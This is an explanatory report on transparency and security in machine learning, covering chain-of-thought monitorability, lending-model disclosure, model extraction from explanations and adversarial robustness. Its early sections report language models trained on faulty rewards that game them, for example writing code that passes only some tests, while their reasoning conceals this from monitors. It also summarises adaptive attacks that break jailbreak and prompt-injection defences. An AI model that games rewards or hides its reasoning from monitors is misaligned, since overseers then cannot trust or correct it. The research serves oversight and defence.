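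The effects of individual training choices are also mixed. When the team let the smaller model write answers of up to 8,192 tokens during training instead of 4,096, it did slightly better on the tasks, but its average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, a modest trade-off. Training on very hard problems harmed both. Monitorability reached only 0.21, compared with 0.39 for easy problems, and the model performed worse, probably because it rarely found a correct answer to learn from.

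The most useful training data came from exercises in following precise instructions. When Xiong and colleagues added these exercises after general training, the best score rose from 0.42 to 0.57 in the smaller model and from 0.54 to 0.64 in the larger one. Training the smaller model on these exercises alone substantially reduced its ability, so the order and mixture of the data matter.

These scores may overstate how much the reasoning reveals. In the more monitorable versions, the answer drew more on the question and less on the written reasoning. The tests work by changing the question, so a model can score well by attending closely to the question, even if its reasoning has little to do with its answer. In a separate test, the team altered the end of the reasoning and checked whether the answer changed. The results mostly agreed with the main score for the larger model, but less consistently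 for the smaller one.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers consider releasing an earlier version of a model if its monitorability falls during training. The earlier version may be less capable, so they recommend weighing monitorability alongside other safety measures instead of protecting it in every case. For example, they would consider it reasonable to supervise a model's reasoning more closely if this made the model much safer and only slightly less monitorable.

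### Rewards that do not match the request

Reasoning can also become uninformative when developers mistakenly reward the model for the wrong thing. Suppose the software firm tells its model to judge whether applicants can repay, but rewards it for agreeing with past decisions by officers who disliked freelancers. The model may learn to decline freelancers while its reasoning is still about their ability to repay.

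Yan and Hewitt (2026) created such mismatches on purpose in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In one task, they asked three language models to stay under a word limit but rewarded them for exceeding it. In another, the models compared two answers that people considered equally good, and earned the most by preferring the one from Google's Gemini. In the third, the researchers asked the models to write correct programs but rewarded them for programs that passed only some of the tests.

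The models learned to do what the rewards favoured, but most of their reasoning was still about the request. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the outputs that followed the faulty reward. A stronger monitor helped little, because it can't find information that the reasoning doesn't contain. In some programming runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases like "Output code".

As a remedy, Yan and Hewitt had another language model compare outputs that had earned high and low rewards and describe what the reward seemed to favour. They then repeated the training, showing the model this description in half of its attempts but leaving it out of the text the model was trained on. The model thus learned to state the goal in its reasoning without being told it. The table shows how often the models did what the faulty reward favoured, alongside their monitorability scores, all averaged over the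 three models.

| Task | Followed the faulty reward, ordinary training | With the remedy | Monitorability, ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word limit | 100% | 78% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Comparing answers | 98% | 100% | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Programming | 62% | 60% | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The monitor now flagged 85% of the outputs that followed the faulty reward. Most of the models still behaved as badly as before, so developers using the method would still have to correct the reward. The method also made the monitor more likely to flag some models trained on the right reward, particularly when comparing answers, and it requires a second round of training, which uses more computing power.

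### Training that restores readability

Developers often shorten a model's reasoning to save money. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured what this does to readability and how much of the loss further training can repair. They first rewarded a model with about 120 billion parameters for correct but shorter answers. Then they trained it to write reasoning that is informative about its answer, using the reward

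r = (1/|o|) [ log π(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

Here x is the question, z the reasoning, o the answer that followed it, and |o| the answer's length. The model writes n pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, for the same question, and π is the probability it gives to the answer after reading one of them. The reward compares the answer's probability after the reasoning it followed with its average probability over all n pieces.

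Suppose there are four attempts and the answer is a single token. Its probability is 0.8 after the reasoning that produced it and 0.2 after the reasoning from each of the other three attempts. The average is 0.35, so the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If the model had written "Output code" all four times, the probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. To keep the words' usual meaning, it also penalises the model if the answers that follow the same reasoning change too much.

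A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how easily a person could follow it and whether it contained every step needed to reach the answer. GPQA-Diamond is a test of difficult science questions, MMLU-Pro covers many subjects, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

| Test | Accuracy: original | Shortened | Restored | Readability: original | Shortened | Share of the loss recovered |
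|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.4% | 44.3% | 46.6% | 3.79 | 3.48 | 56% |
| MMLU-Pro | 78.6% | 75.5% | 76.7% | 3.96 | 3.87 | 42% |
| AIME | 77.9% | 58.8% | 64.2% | 3.87 | 3.63 | 24% |

Accuracy and readability both fell when the model's reasoning became shorter, and both rose when Anwar and colleagues used training to restore it. Here, both conflicted with using less computation. On the science questions, the median length of the reasoning fell from 681 tokens to 230, then rose to 311 after that training, so the model kept about four fifths of the savings.

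When they applied the same training to the original, unshortened model, accuracy hardly changed on the science questions (49.6%) or MMLU-Pro (79.0%). It rose to 80.8% on AIME, but that gain may be due to chance because there were only 60 problems. These results count against the idea that readable reasoning must be less accurate, though they come from one model and depend on another model's rating.

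Anwar and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning influenced the answer by checking how often at least one passage of it clearly changed the probability of the final answer. On the science questions, shortening had reduced this rate from 42% to 37%, and the restoring training brought it back to 42%. The margins of error are larger than these differences, so the result is encouraging at best.

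Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, trained models more directly to describe how added information affected their answers. Monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of three training methods, three models and three monitors, by 0.01 to 30.5 points on a 100-point scale.

They also showed that the usual score can be too high. Suppose a model gives the hinted answer 80 times in 100 with the hint and 20 times in 100 without it. At least 60 of the 80 answers were then due to the hint, but nobody can tell which ones. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, it may have caught 48 of those 60, or 80%. The usual score uses this best case. In the worst case, 20 of the flagged answers would have occurred anyway, and the monitor caught only 28 of the 60, or 47%. When Fu and colleagues assumed the worst case, monitorability still rose in 26 of the 27 combinations.

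Fu and colleagues' main results concern monitorability, not general ability, so they don't show whether the models became worse at other work. They also caution that higher scores do not prove that the reasoning reflects how a model reached its answer.

### When people see how a system works

A loan officer may use a monitor badly even if it reads reasoning well. Two experiments from 2021 showed that understandable systems can lead people to make worse decisions even when the system's accuracy stays the same.

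Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Some could see how the model calculated its prices, while others saw only the result. People were better at predicting a simple model's prices when they could see how it worked, which means the model had higher simulatability. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at noticing when it had made a large mistake. The extra detail may have distracted them from the apartment itself.

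Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explaining individual recommendations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, including when it was wrong. A person who finds an explanation plausible may stop looking for reasons to reject the recommendation.

Suppose an officer at the bank reviews 60 files a day and the system's recommendation is wrong on six of them.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
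|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations she corrects | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Right recommendations she overturns | 1 of 54 | 0 of 54 |
| Wrong final decisions | 3 | 4 |

The system is right 90% of the time in both columns, so a test of the model alone would not show the difference. Greater trust can also improve the officer's decisions. If she had been overturning five right recommendations a day before she saw explanations, and none afterwards, her wrong decisions would have fallen from seven to four. Explanations improve the final decisions only if they prevent more unjustified corrections than justified ones.

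By the same arithmetic, a less accurate model can lead to fewer wrong decisions. If a readable scorecard were wrong on seven files instead of six, but the officer corrected five of those errors and overturned nothing else, only two wrong decisions would remain. She might manage this if the scorecard clearly showed that a yearly income of €2,400 had caused a refusal, but the experiment with apartment prices is a reason not to assume she would.

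The bank can find out by adding files with known errors to the officers' normal work, some with explanations and some without. It should count accepted wrong advice and rejected right advice separately, because the overall rate of agreement with the system would rise whether officers accepted more wrong advice or more right advice. It could also have officers write down their own view of a file before they see the recommendation, and check whether they then catch more of the planted errors.

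## Whether disclosure makes a system easier to attack or game

Fraudsters and honest applicants who want a better score can both read whatever a bank publishes about its screening system. Researchers disagree about how much harm this does and whether keeping the information secret would prevent it.

### Two arguments about secrecy

The argument for secrecy is that attackers do better when they know more about the system. If a fraudster has the model's weights, he can calculate which small change to his application would raise the score fastest. If he sees only the scores, he has to find that change by trial and error, and if he sees nothing, he has to guess. Sanderson and colleagues warn that people can exploit what a company discloses about its system, and advise designers to decide who should see which information.

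The argument against secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns the whole method. Only the key, which the sender can easily change, should need to stay secret. In 2016, Moritz Hardt and colleagues made a similar point about AI systems, writing that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem" because information can leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenSCHUFA, which gathered data from volunteers to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the German credit agency SCHUFA.

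A trained model differs from a cipher, though. The bank can replace a leaked key in seconds, but if the weights leak, it has to train a new model, which may well have the same weaknesses. Good ciphers also stay secure when everyone knows the method, whereas even the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard fails on about a quarter of attacked images. The bank should therefore not rely on secrecy, although it may still help.

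### What it costs to reveal a defence

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measures how much security a defender loses by revealing only whether it has defended its image classifier, for example by adversarial training.

The study covered attackers who have no access to the target model. They alter an image until it fools a stand-in model of their own, then submit it once to the target, hoping to fool that too. They must choose either a defended model or an ordinary one as the stand-in.

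The team tried nine attacks on 181 models, using 18 of the models as stand-ins for the target. The attacks usually worked best when the stand-in was the same kind of model as the target. On CIFAR-10, undefended targets got 77% of the images wrong on average when the attacker used an undefended stand-in, but 21 to 28% with a defended one. Defended targets got 15% wrong with an undefended stand-in and 19 to 21% with a defended one. An attacker therefore benefits from knowing what kind of model the target is.

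Fenaux and colleagues treated the situation as a game to work out how much the attacker gains. The table shows the target's error rate on ImageNet under one of the attacks, VNI-FGSM, which the attacker wants to raise and the defender wants to lower.

| Attacker's stand-in | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

Suppose the defender keeps its choice secret. If it always used a defended model, the attacker would learn to use a defended stand-in, and the error rate would be 36.41%. The defender can do slightly better by sometimes using an undefended model, because the defended stand-in then produces only 34.84% errors. But if it did this too often, the attacker would switch to an undefended stand-in and produce 58.16%. The best share of undefended models, p, makes both stand-ins equally good for the attacker:

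58.16p + 30.01(1 − p) = 34.84p + 36.41(1 − p)

The solution is p = 0.2153, and the error rate is then 36.07% whichever stand-in he uses.

Now suppose the defender has to announce its choice first. If it announces an undefended model, the attacker picks the matching stand-in and the model gets 58.16% of images wrong. If it announces a defended model, the error rate is 36.41%. The defender therefore announces a defended model, and disclosure raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, from 36.07% to 36.41%, or about 17 more mistakes in 5,000 images.

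Disclosure made the defender worse off in 11 of 18 cases (nine attacks, each tested on ImageNet and CIFAR-10), by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure left the defender 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security, even when the defender reveals this little.

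### Where the cost comes from

That conclusion depends on the assumption, which Fenaux and colleagues state explicitly, that a defender who discloses must commit to one kind of model. A defender who keeps the model secret may choose the kind at random, so the comparison varies both disclosure and the freedom to randomize.

The *minimax theorem*, which John von Neumann proved in 1928, separates them. It covers games with a finite number of choices in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let V(p, q) be the average error rate when the defender uses an undefended model with probability p and the attacker uses an undefended stand-in with probability q. Then

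min over p of [ max over q of V(p, q) ] = max over q of [ min over p of V(p, q) ]

The left side of the equation gives the result when the defender announces its probabilities first and the attacker responds, and the right side gives the result when the order is reversed. Because the two sides are equal, neither player loses anything by announcing its probabilities first.

In the ImageNet game, the defender could publish that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time and a defended one 78.47% of the time. The attacker would get an average error rate of 36.07% with either stand-in, the same as under secrecy. The defender has to hide only the result of each random draw, which has the same role as the key in Kerckhoffs' cipher. If it published the draws too, the attacker could match every one of them and raise the average error rate to 41.09%.

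Another, simpler reason to doubt that attackers' knowledge explains the 0.34 points is that the error rates in the table include mistakes the models make without any attack. These are 24.22% for the undefended models and 28.34% for the defended ones. If we subtract them, an attack using the defended stand-in adds 10.62 points to the undefended model's errors and 8.07 to the defended model's. The attack then does more damage to the undefended model whichever stand-in the attacker uses, so the defender never has a reason to use that model and loses nothing by disclosing. The same subtraction removes the loss in seven of the 11 cases. A defender may reasonably care about all its mistakes, as Fenaux and colleagues assume. But in those seven cases, a defender that discloses loses only the chance to use a more accurate model occasionally.

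An attacker also hardly needs the announcement, because his best strategy in the secret version of the game is already to use a defended stand-in about 95% of the time.

None of this applies to larger disclosures, such as publishing the weights. The most damaging attack in Fenaux and colleagues' tests on defended CIFAR-10 models still left about 71% of images correctly classified. In Bunzel's comparison of adversarially trained models, attackers with full access and the same limit on changes left an average of 53% correctly classified. The two studies used different sets of models, so the gap of 17 or 18 points is only a rough guide, but it is far larger than any difference in the game.

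Publication also helped the defenders. Earlier tests of these attacks had used only undefended stand-ins. The best attack using an undefended stand-in raised the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models by 4.61 points, while the best attack using a defended one raised it by 17.19. Fenaux and colleagues could discover this because other researchers had published their defended models, which attackers can also download.

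### Defences that hid the gradient

The history of published defences better supports Kerckhoffs' view. An attacker who can see a model normally searches for the most damaging change the way adversarial training does, by following the gradient of the loss. In the years before 2018, several teams proposed defences that made this gradient useless.

One way to do this is to round the input. If software rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 10, a change from 52 to 53 has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero and the attacker's search has no direction to follow. The model then looks robust, but it may be as easy to fool as before, because a change from 54 to 56 still reaches it as a jump from 50 to 60.

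Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed in 2018 how to get around such defences. If a defence uses rounding, the attacker calculates the gradient as if rounding left the input unchanged, which is roughly true, and then tests the result on the real system. If a defence alters the input at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random alterations. The researchers examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted, all of which were claimed to hold against attackers with full access. Seven relied on obscured gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

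The developers had not meant to rely on secrecy, and most had probably misunderstood why their defences seemed to work. They found out because they had published enough for others to test the defences. A bank that bought one of these defences from a supplier who kept the method secret would have had the same weakness, with nobody to point it out.

Defences for language models show the same pattern. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

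These results are a reason to test a defence against an attacker who knows everything about it. But the researchers who broke the defences knew how they worked, so the results don't show whether secrecy would slow an attacker down.

### What explanations leak

An explanation discloses something about one decision, but people can combine many explanations. Suppose the bank's model scores an application by multiplying each of 20 features by a weight and adding the results to a constant. Someone who can submit any application and see its score needs 21 applications to work out the weights and the constant. If the bank also reports how much the score would change per unit of each feature, one application is enough.

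Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) proved a similar result for simple neural networks. With this kind of explanation, the number of queries someone needs to copy the network depends on its size and no longer on the number of input features. In their experiments, copying a model from explanations took orders of magnitude fewer queries than copying it from predictions.

The other kinds of explanation also reveal information about the model. Anyone who knows the averages in the comparison group can work out the weights of an additive model from its Shapley values. If an applicant earns €10,000 more than average and income contributes 0.2 to his score, each euro adds 0.00002. A sentence such as "with an income of €27,000 we would have approved this loan" reveals a point close to the boundary between approval and refusal. Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed in 2020 that such statements can be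 enough to build an accurate copy of the model. Members of an online forum could collect several hundred refusal letters and try this.

A model's written reasoning may be the most useful material for training other models to copy its abilities. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek greatly improved six smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning written by its R1 model. DeepSeek did this with its own model, but a competitor could use published reasoning in the same way.

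Copying a model costs its owner money and makes the model easier to attack. Li, Qi and colleagues (2021) note in *Trustworthy AI* that what attackers learn by stealing a model helps them create adversarial examples. In Fenaux and colleagues' terms, the copy is a nearly perfect stand-in for the original.

Explanations can also reveal whose data a model learned from. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick (2021) studied this risk in gradient-based explanations. A model is usually more certain about examples it was trained on, so small changes to them hardly affect the model's output, and the numbers in the explanation tend to vary less. An outsider can use this to guess whether a person was in the training data. For the bank's model, a correct guess would reveal that the person had once borrowed from the bank. Explanations that show similar past cases expose training data more directly,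 because the cases come from it.

Later, Xinjian Luo and colleagues (2022) reconstructed people's private inputs from their Shapley values. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) inferred whether an applicant's data had been used to train a model, using statements about what the applicant would have to change.

The bank can reduce these risks while still explaining its decisions. Most of the attacks need many queries chosen by the attacker, whereas a real applicant gets one explanation of one decision. Limiting how often someone may apply, and rounding the income figure in the explanation to the nearest thousand euros, would make copying the model slower. Adding random noise to explanations would better protect the privacy of past borrowers in the training data, but a refused applicant would then get an explanation that matches the model less closely.

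### When applicants adapt to a known rule

Most people who change their behaviour because of a lending rule only want the loan and are not attackers in the usual sense. Hardt and colleagues modelled this in 2016 as a game in which the bank first commits to a rule, and each applicant then changes his features if approval is worth more to him than the change costs.

Suppose the bank uses a scorecard and wants to lend to everyone whose real score is at least 200. Approval is worth €500 to each applicant, and applicants can buy extra points at €10 each, for example by holding several credit cards, which doesn't help predict whether they will repay. If the bank publishes a threshold of 200, everyone up to 50 points short will buy the difference, and the bank will end up lending to people with real scores as low as 150.

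A bank that expects this can publish a threshold of 250 instead. Only people with real scores of 200 or more can afford to climb to 250, so the bank lends to exactly the people it wanted, even though everyone knows the rule. The applicants bear the cost, because someone with a real score of 210 has to spend €400 on points that are worth nothing to anybody.

The solution works because every applicant pays the same price for a point. If some pay €5 a point and others pay €20, no single threshold is right for both groups. The first group can add 100 points, so anyone in it with a real score of 150 or more will reach the threshold of 250. The second group can add only 25 points, so good applicants with real scores between 200 and 225 will fail.

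Adaptation can also be beneficial. If the rule rewards paying off an overdue debt, people who do so may become better borrowers. Disclosure is most harmful when a rule relies on features that are easy to change and have no effect on repayment.

People do respond to such rules. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who was eligible for a social programme. The manipulation that followed was worth about 7% of the national health and social security budget. After other researchers added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census in Indonesia, people under-reported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

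### Measuring the cost of transparency in Kenya

*Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes a field experiment in Nairobi that provides the best measurement of the harm from disclosure. Lenders in Kenya offer small loans through apps and judge people by how they use their phones. The researchers could not legally lend money, so they built an app that collected the same kind of data and paid cash rewards. It ran on the phones of 1,557 people.

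In the first weeks, the app either asked for nothing or paid people to change one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were much easier to change than calls, and outgoing messages were easier than incoming ones.

They assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square. If someone naturally makes x₀ calls a week, and moving to x calls costs him ½c(x − x₀)², then a reward of β per call leads him to make

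x = x₀ + β/c

calls. The estimated c was 0.035 for outgoing texts and 0.48 for outgoing calls. A reward of 0.35 cents per text would therefore produce ten more texts a week, while the same reward per call would produce less than one more call.

A standard rule predicts a person's income, say, from natural behaviour. It chooses α and β to minimise the average of (y − α − βx₀)², where y is the correct payment. The *strategy-robust* rule instead minimises the average of

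(y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))²

and so takes people's reactions into account in advance. If everyone reacted equally, the bank could simply subtract the same amount from everyone's score. The difficulty, as with the scorecard, is that people differ. The researchers estimated that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change his behaviour as someone at the 10th. The robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that are easy to change. For income, it cut the weight on outgoing texts from −0.395 to −0.107 but the weight on outgoing calls only from 0.625 to 0.542.

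In the last phase, the app offered users up to 1,000 shillings if it classified them as, for instance, high earners. Half of the design varied the rule, and the other half varied what people knew. Everyone was told the target and the reward, but people in the transparent condition also saw the formula in plain language and could move sliders to see what different behaviour would earn them (Björkegren et al., 2026, online appendix).

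The table shows the typical error in the payments, in US dollars, for all the targets together.

| | Standard rule | Strategy-robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | 3.78 | 3.71 |
| Disclosed | 4.64 | 4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule increased its error by 23%. Disclosing the robust rule instead led to an error only 9.3% higher than that of the secret standard rule, though the uncertainty range is wide, at roughly 1% to 18%. For a lender that already used the robust rule in secret, disclosure would raise the error by 11%, from 3.71 to 4.13. Most of the damage from disclosure therefore came from using a rule that ignored people's reactions, but some remained even with the robust rule.

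The result is an average over several targets. For income alone, the disclosed robust rule did better than the disclosed standard one, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The rules were also weak predictors, since phone use explained less than 3% of the variation in income.

The experiment probably overstates how much disclosure would hurt the bank, for two reasons. First, people received a calculator and an exact formula with only three ingredients, which is far more than an explanation under the GDPR would contain. Second, the formula was unusually well hidden from everyone else. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later got the secret version of the same task, and people who didn't know the formula often changed their behaviour in the wrong direction. Real borrowers have years to share what they learn. On the other hand, they would also have years to find easier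 ways of gaming a published rule, and a loan can be worth much more than $10.

### When secrecy lowers accuracy

Secrecy can make a bank's own decisions worse. Ghalme and colleagues studied a bank that expects gaming and sets its rule accordingly, but keeps the rule secret. Applicants try to infer the rule from the bank's decisions about their friends.

In the scorecard example, the bank wants to approve everyone with a real score of at least 200, but it sets the threshold at 250 because it expects these applicants to raise their scores. If the threshold is secret, applicants might conclude from their friends' results that it is 245. Those with real scores from 200 to 245 then raise their scores only to 245, and those between 245 and 250 do nothing because they believe they already qualify. The bank declines both groups, even though it meant to approve them.

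The applicants' guess is only five points too low, but the bank loses every good applicant with a real score between 200 and 250. If 2% of applicants have real scores between 245 and 250, and 20% between 200 and 250, a misunderstanding about 2% of applicants leads to wrong decisions about 20%. A guess five points too high does much less damage, because only applicants with real scores between 200 and 205 give up, thinking the threshold is out of reach.

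Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the *price of opacity*:

price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the bank's rule and f̂ is what applicants believe the rule is. The first term is the bank's error rate when applicants respond to that belief, and the second is its error rate when they know the rule. If the difference is positive, the bank would make fewer mistakes by publishing its rule.

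Secrecy can also help the bank. If the bank had not expected gaming and had left its threshold at 200, applicants who guessed 195 would stop just short of it, and the bank would avoid lending to people it should turn down. So secrecy tends to help a bank that has not prepared for gaming, but it can hurt one that has.

In Kenya, even the robust rule had lower error when it was kept secret. This doesn't contradict the theory, because people had little chance to form a belief about the rule. Their payments also rose gradually with their behaviour, so nobody could lose the whole payment by stopping just short of a threshold. A loan decision with a fixed threshold is closer to the case Ghalme and colleagues describe.

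The bank could avoid the loss without publishing its threshold if it knew what applicants believed, since it could then set the threshold to match. But it would have to find out what thousands of people had heard from their friends, and it would be far easier to change those beliefs by announcing the threshold. In experiments with a large set of loan requests, Ghalme and colleagues found that the price of opacity can be quite large. Secrecy most harmed applicants with few social connections, who had fewer results from which to guess the rule.

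## Where understanding and robustness support each other

Models that resist attacks are often easier to understand, at least among image classifiers, even though publishing information about a model can help attackers. Tocchetti and colleagues found that some researchers use explanations to make models more robust, while others test whether explanations stay stable when the input changes slightly. The loan officer needs stable explanations because she can't judge when to step in from one that changes for no good reason.

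### Why robust image models are easier to read

A common explanation of an image classifier's output is the *gradient*, which measures how strongly the score would respond to a small change in each pixel. It can be drawn as a picture in which the most sensitive pixels are brightest. This picture usually looks like noise for an ordinary classifier, but Tsipras and colleagues reported in 2018 that it often shows the outline of the object for an adversarially trained one.

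Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain this by what each model relies on. For them, a feature f is any number that software can compute from an input x. It is useful if it tends to agree with the correct label y, which is +1 or −1:

E[ y · f(x) ] > 0

It is also robust if it still tends to agree after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ:

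E[ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

In the artificial loan task from Tsipras and colleagues' proof, the repayment record is right 95% of the time, so its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attack that shifts every feature by 0.06 lowers this only to 0.84. An ordinary model relies on the spending details, but the same attack lowers the usefulness of each one from 0.03 to −0.03. Adversarial training calculates the loss after the attack, when relying on the spending details causes mistakes, so the model learns to ignore them.

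If both models simply add up weighted features, their gradients are those weights. The ordinary model's gradient is spread over thousands of minor details, while the robust model's gradient is concentrated on the repayment record. In photographs, many minor details are patterns people can't see, so a gradient that highlights them looks like noise.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by rebuilding CIFAR-10 in two ways. For the first version, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated image until a robust model's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original photograph. A new model trained on these images in the ordinary way was fairly robust. For the second version, they rebuilt the images with an ordinary model instead of a robust one, and the new model trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness.

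For the other version, they altered each photograph slightly until an ordinary model mistook it for another class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "cat". A model trained only on these images still classified ordinary test photographs well. The invisible patterns must therefore carry real information about the classes.

This doesn't explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher had constructed some that don't use such patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of model weights.

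If an ordinary model relies partly on patterns that people can't see, an explanation that makes sense to people must leave out some of those patterns. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers can't get explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model without changing how they train it.

### Training a model to keep its explanation stable

*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tests the reverse by training a model for stable explanations and checking whether it becomes more robust. The paper uses *class activation maps*, which give each region of an image a number for how much it supports a class. Each class has its own map, whose numbers add up to the model's score for that class.

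Suppose a model scores a photograph 8 for "monkey" and 2 for "fish". To make "fish" win, an attacker has to close a gap of six points. He can lower one score, raise the other or do both, but the numbers in the two maps must change by at least six in total. The average change per map, D, is therefore at least three. In general,

D(x, x′) ≥ ½ [ f_y(x) − f_y′(x) ]

where x′ is the altered image, y the correct class, y′ the attacker's class, and f the model's score for a class. If training keeps D below this limit for every permitted change, no attack can succeed. It isn't enough to watch one map, because the attacker can put the whole change into the other.

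In one version of the method, the software finds the permitted change to an image that most increases the classification loss, measures how much this alters the maps, and adds a penalty for the difference to the ordinary loss. Developers don't know which wrong class an attacker will choose, so the penalty covers all of them, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Unlike adversarial training, the method doesn't directly train the model to label altered images correctly.

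The table shows the results for handwritten digits (MNIST), CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with fewer, broader classes. The changes allowed in the last column are larger than those the two robust methods used in training.

| Images | Training | Clean accuracy | Same limit as in training | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98% | 89% | 0% |
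| MNIST | Explanation penalty | 95% | 84.5% | 38.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 76.5% | 6% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 72% | 17% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Explanation penalty | 69% | 29% | 22% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Ordinary | 77% | Not reported | 7% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 79% | Not reported | 45.5% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Explanation penalty | 65.5% | Not reported | 54.5% |

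The penalty clearly made the models more robust than ordinary training did. It compared best with adversarial training when attacks were stronger than those used in training. It also lowered clean accuracy, by more than 11 points on Restricted ImageNet. Boopathy and colleagues tested only 200 images, so each figure could be off by up to about seven points. Their adversarial training was also weak, reaching 17% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues reached 45.8% in the same year. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the penalty beats adversarial training done well.

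The benefit depends on which changes developers penalise. When Boopathy and colleagues penalised changes only in the correct class's map, accuracy under the CIFAR-10 attack was 6.5%, hardly better than with ordinary training.

In *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, Pan and Zhang (2021) trained image models one layer at a time, showed a user how each neuron responded to sample images, and kept only the neurons the user found meaningful. They report that the resulting models resisted attacks better, but checking neurons by hand would be impractical for a large model.

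Later work has not confirmed that stable explanations generally make a model robust. In *Are Classification Robustness and Explanation Robustness Really Strongly Correlated?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a term to adversarial training that either discouraged or encouraged changes in the explanation under random noise. In a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack was 35.3% when changes were discouraged, 34.9% when they were encouraged, and 35.1% without the added term. Results were similar on most of their other image datasets, but on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy under attack changed by more than ten percentage points.

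Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness are not strongly linked. They measured an explanation's robustness by trying to make it look like another image's explanation and recording the distance that remained, with a larger distance counting as more robust. This distance was six times as large in the network trained to have changeable explanations, but the explanations in that network also started much further apart. The attack closed about 60% of the distance there and 64% in the other network, so the measure may largely reflect the starting distance.

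The two studies also used different penalties. Boopathy and colleagues looked for the most damaging change and used maps that add up to the class scores, while Chen and colleagues used random noise and other kinds of explanation. The earlier result may well hold for that penalty, but a developer can't assume that every method for stabilising explanations will also stop attacks.

### When the explanation changes but the decision does not

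*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) proposed that similar inputs should not get very different explanations. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) had already shown that common methods can fail this requirement badly. Its attacks searched for the small change to an image that altered the explanation most while leaving the predicted class the same. One version lowered the importance scores of the highest-ranked pixels, and another moved the highlighted area to a region of the attacker's choice.

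"Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile" tested three methods of calculating which pixels matter, using 512 ImageNet photographs and images from CIFAR-10. All three could give very different explanations for images that looked identical to a person. A doctor who used such an explanation to decide where to take a biopsy could sample the wrong tissue even if the diagnosis was right. Influence functions, which trace an output to training examples, were also vulnerable and can mislead an investigator.

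To see why this happens, suppose the bank's model uses the larger of two numbers as its score, one based on income (0.70) and one based on time in the job (0.69). The gradient attributes the score entirely to income. If a slightly longer time in the job raises the second number to 0.71, the score barely changes and the decision stays the same, but the gradient now attributes the score entirely to time in the job. Deep networks have many points where the gradient switches like this.

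Both explanations in the example correctly describe the model, so a better explanation program would not remove the problem. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for largely ignoring differences in the model's outputs. A model can give two images the same label with 95% confidence for one and 55% for the other, and the explanation should then probably change. The paper's test redefines which inputs count as similar and uses a generative network to produce them. It aims to expose weaknesses in the explanation method rather than in the model being explained.

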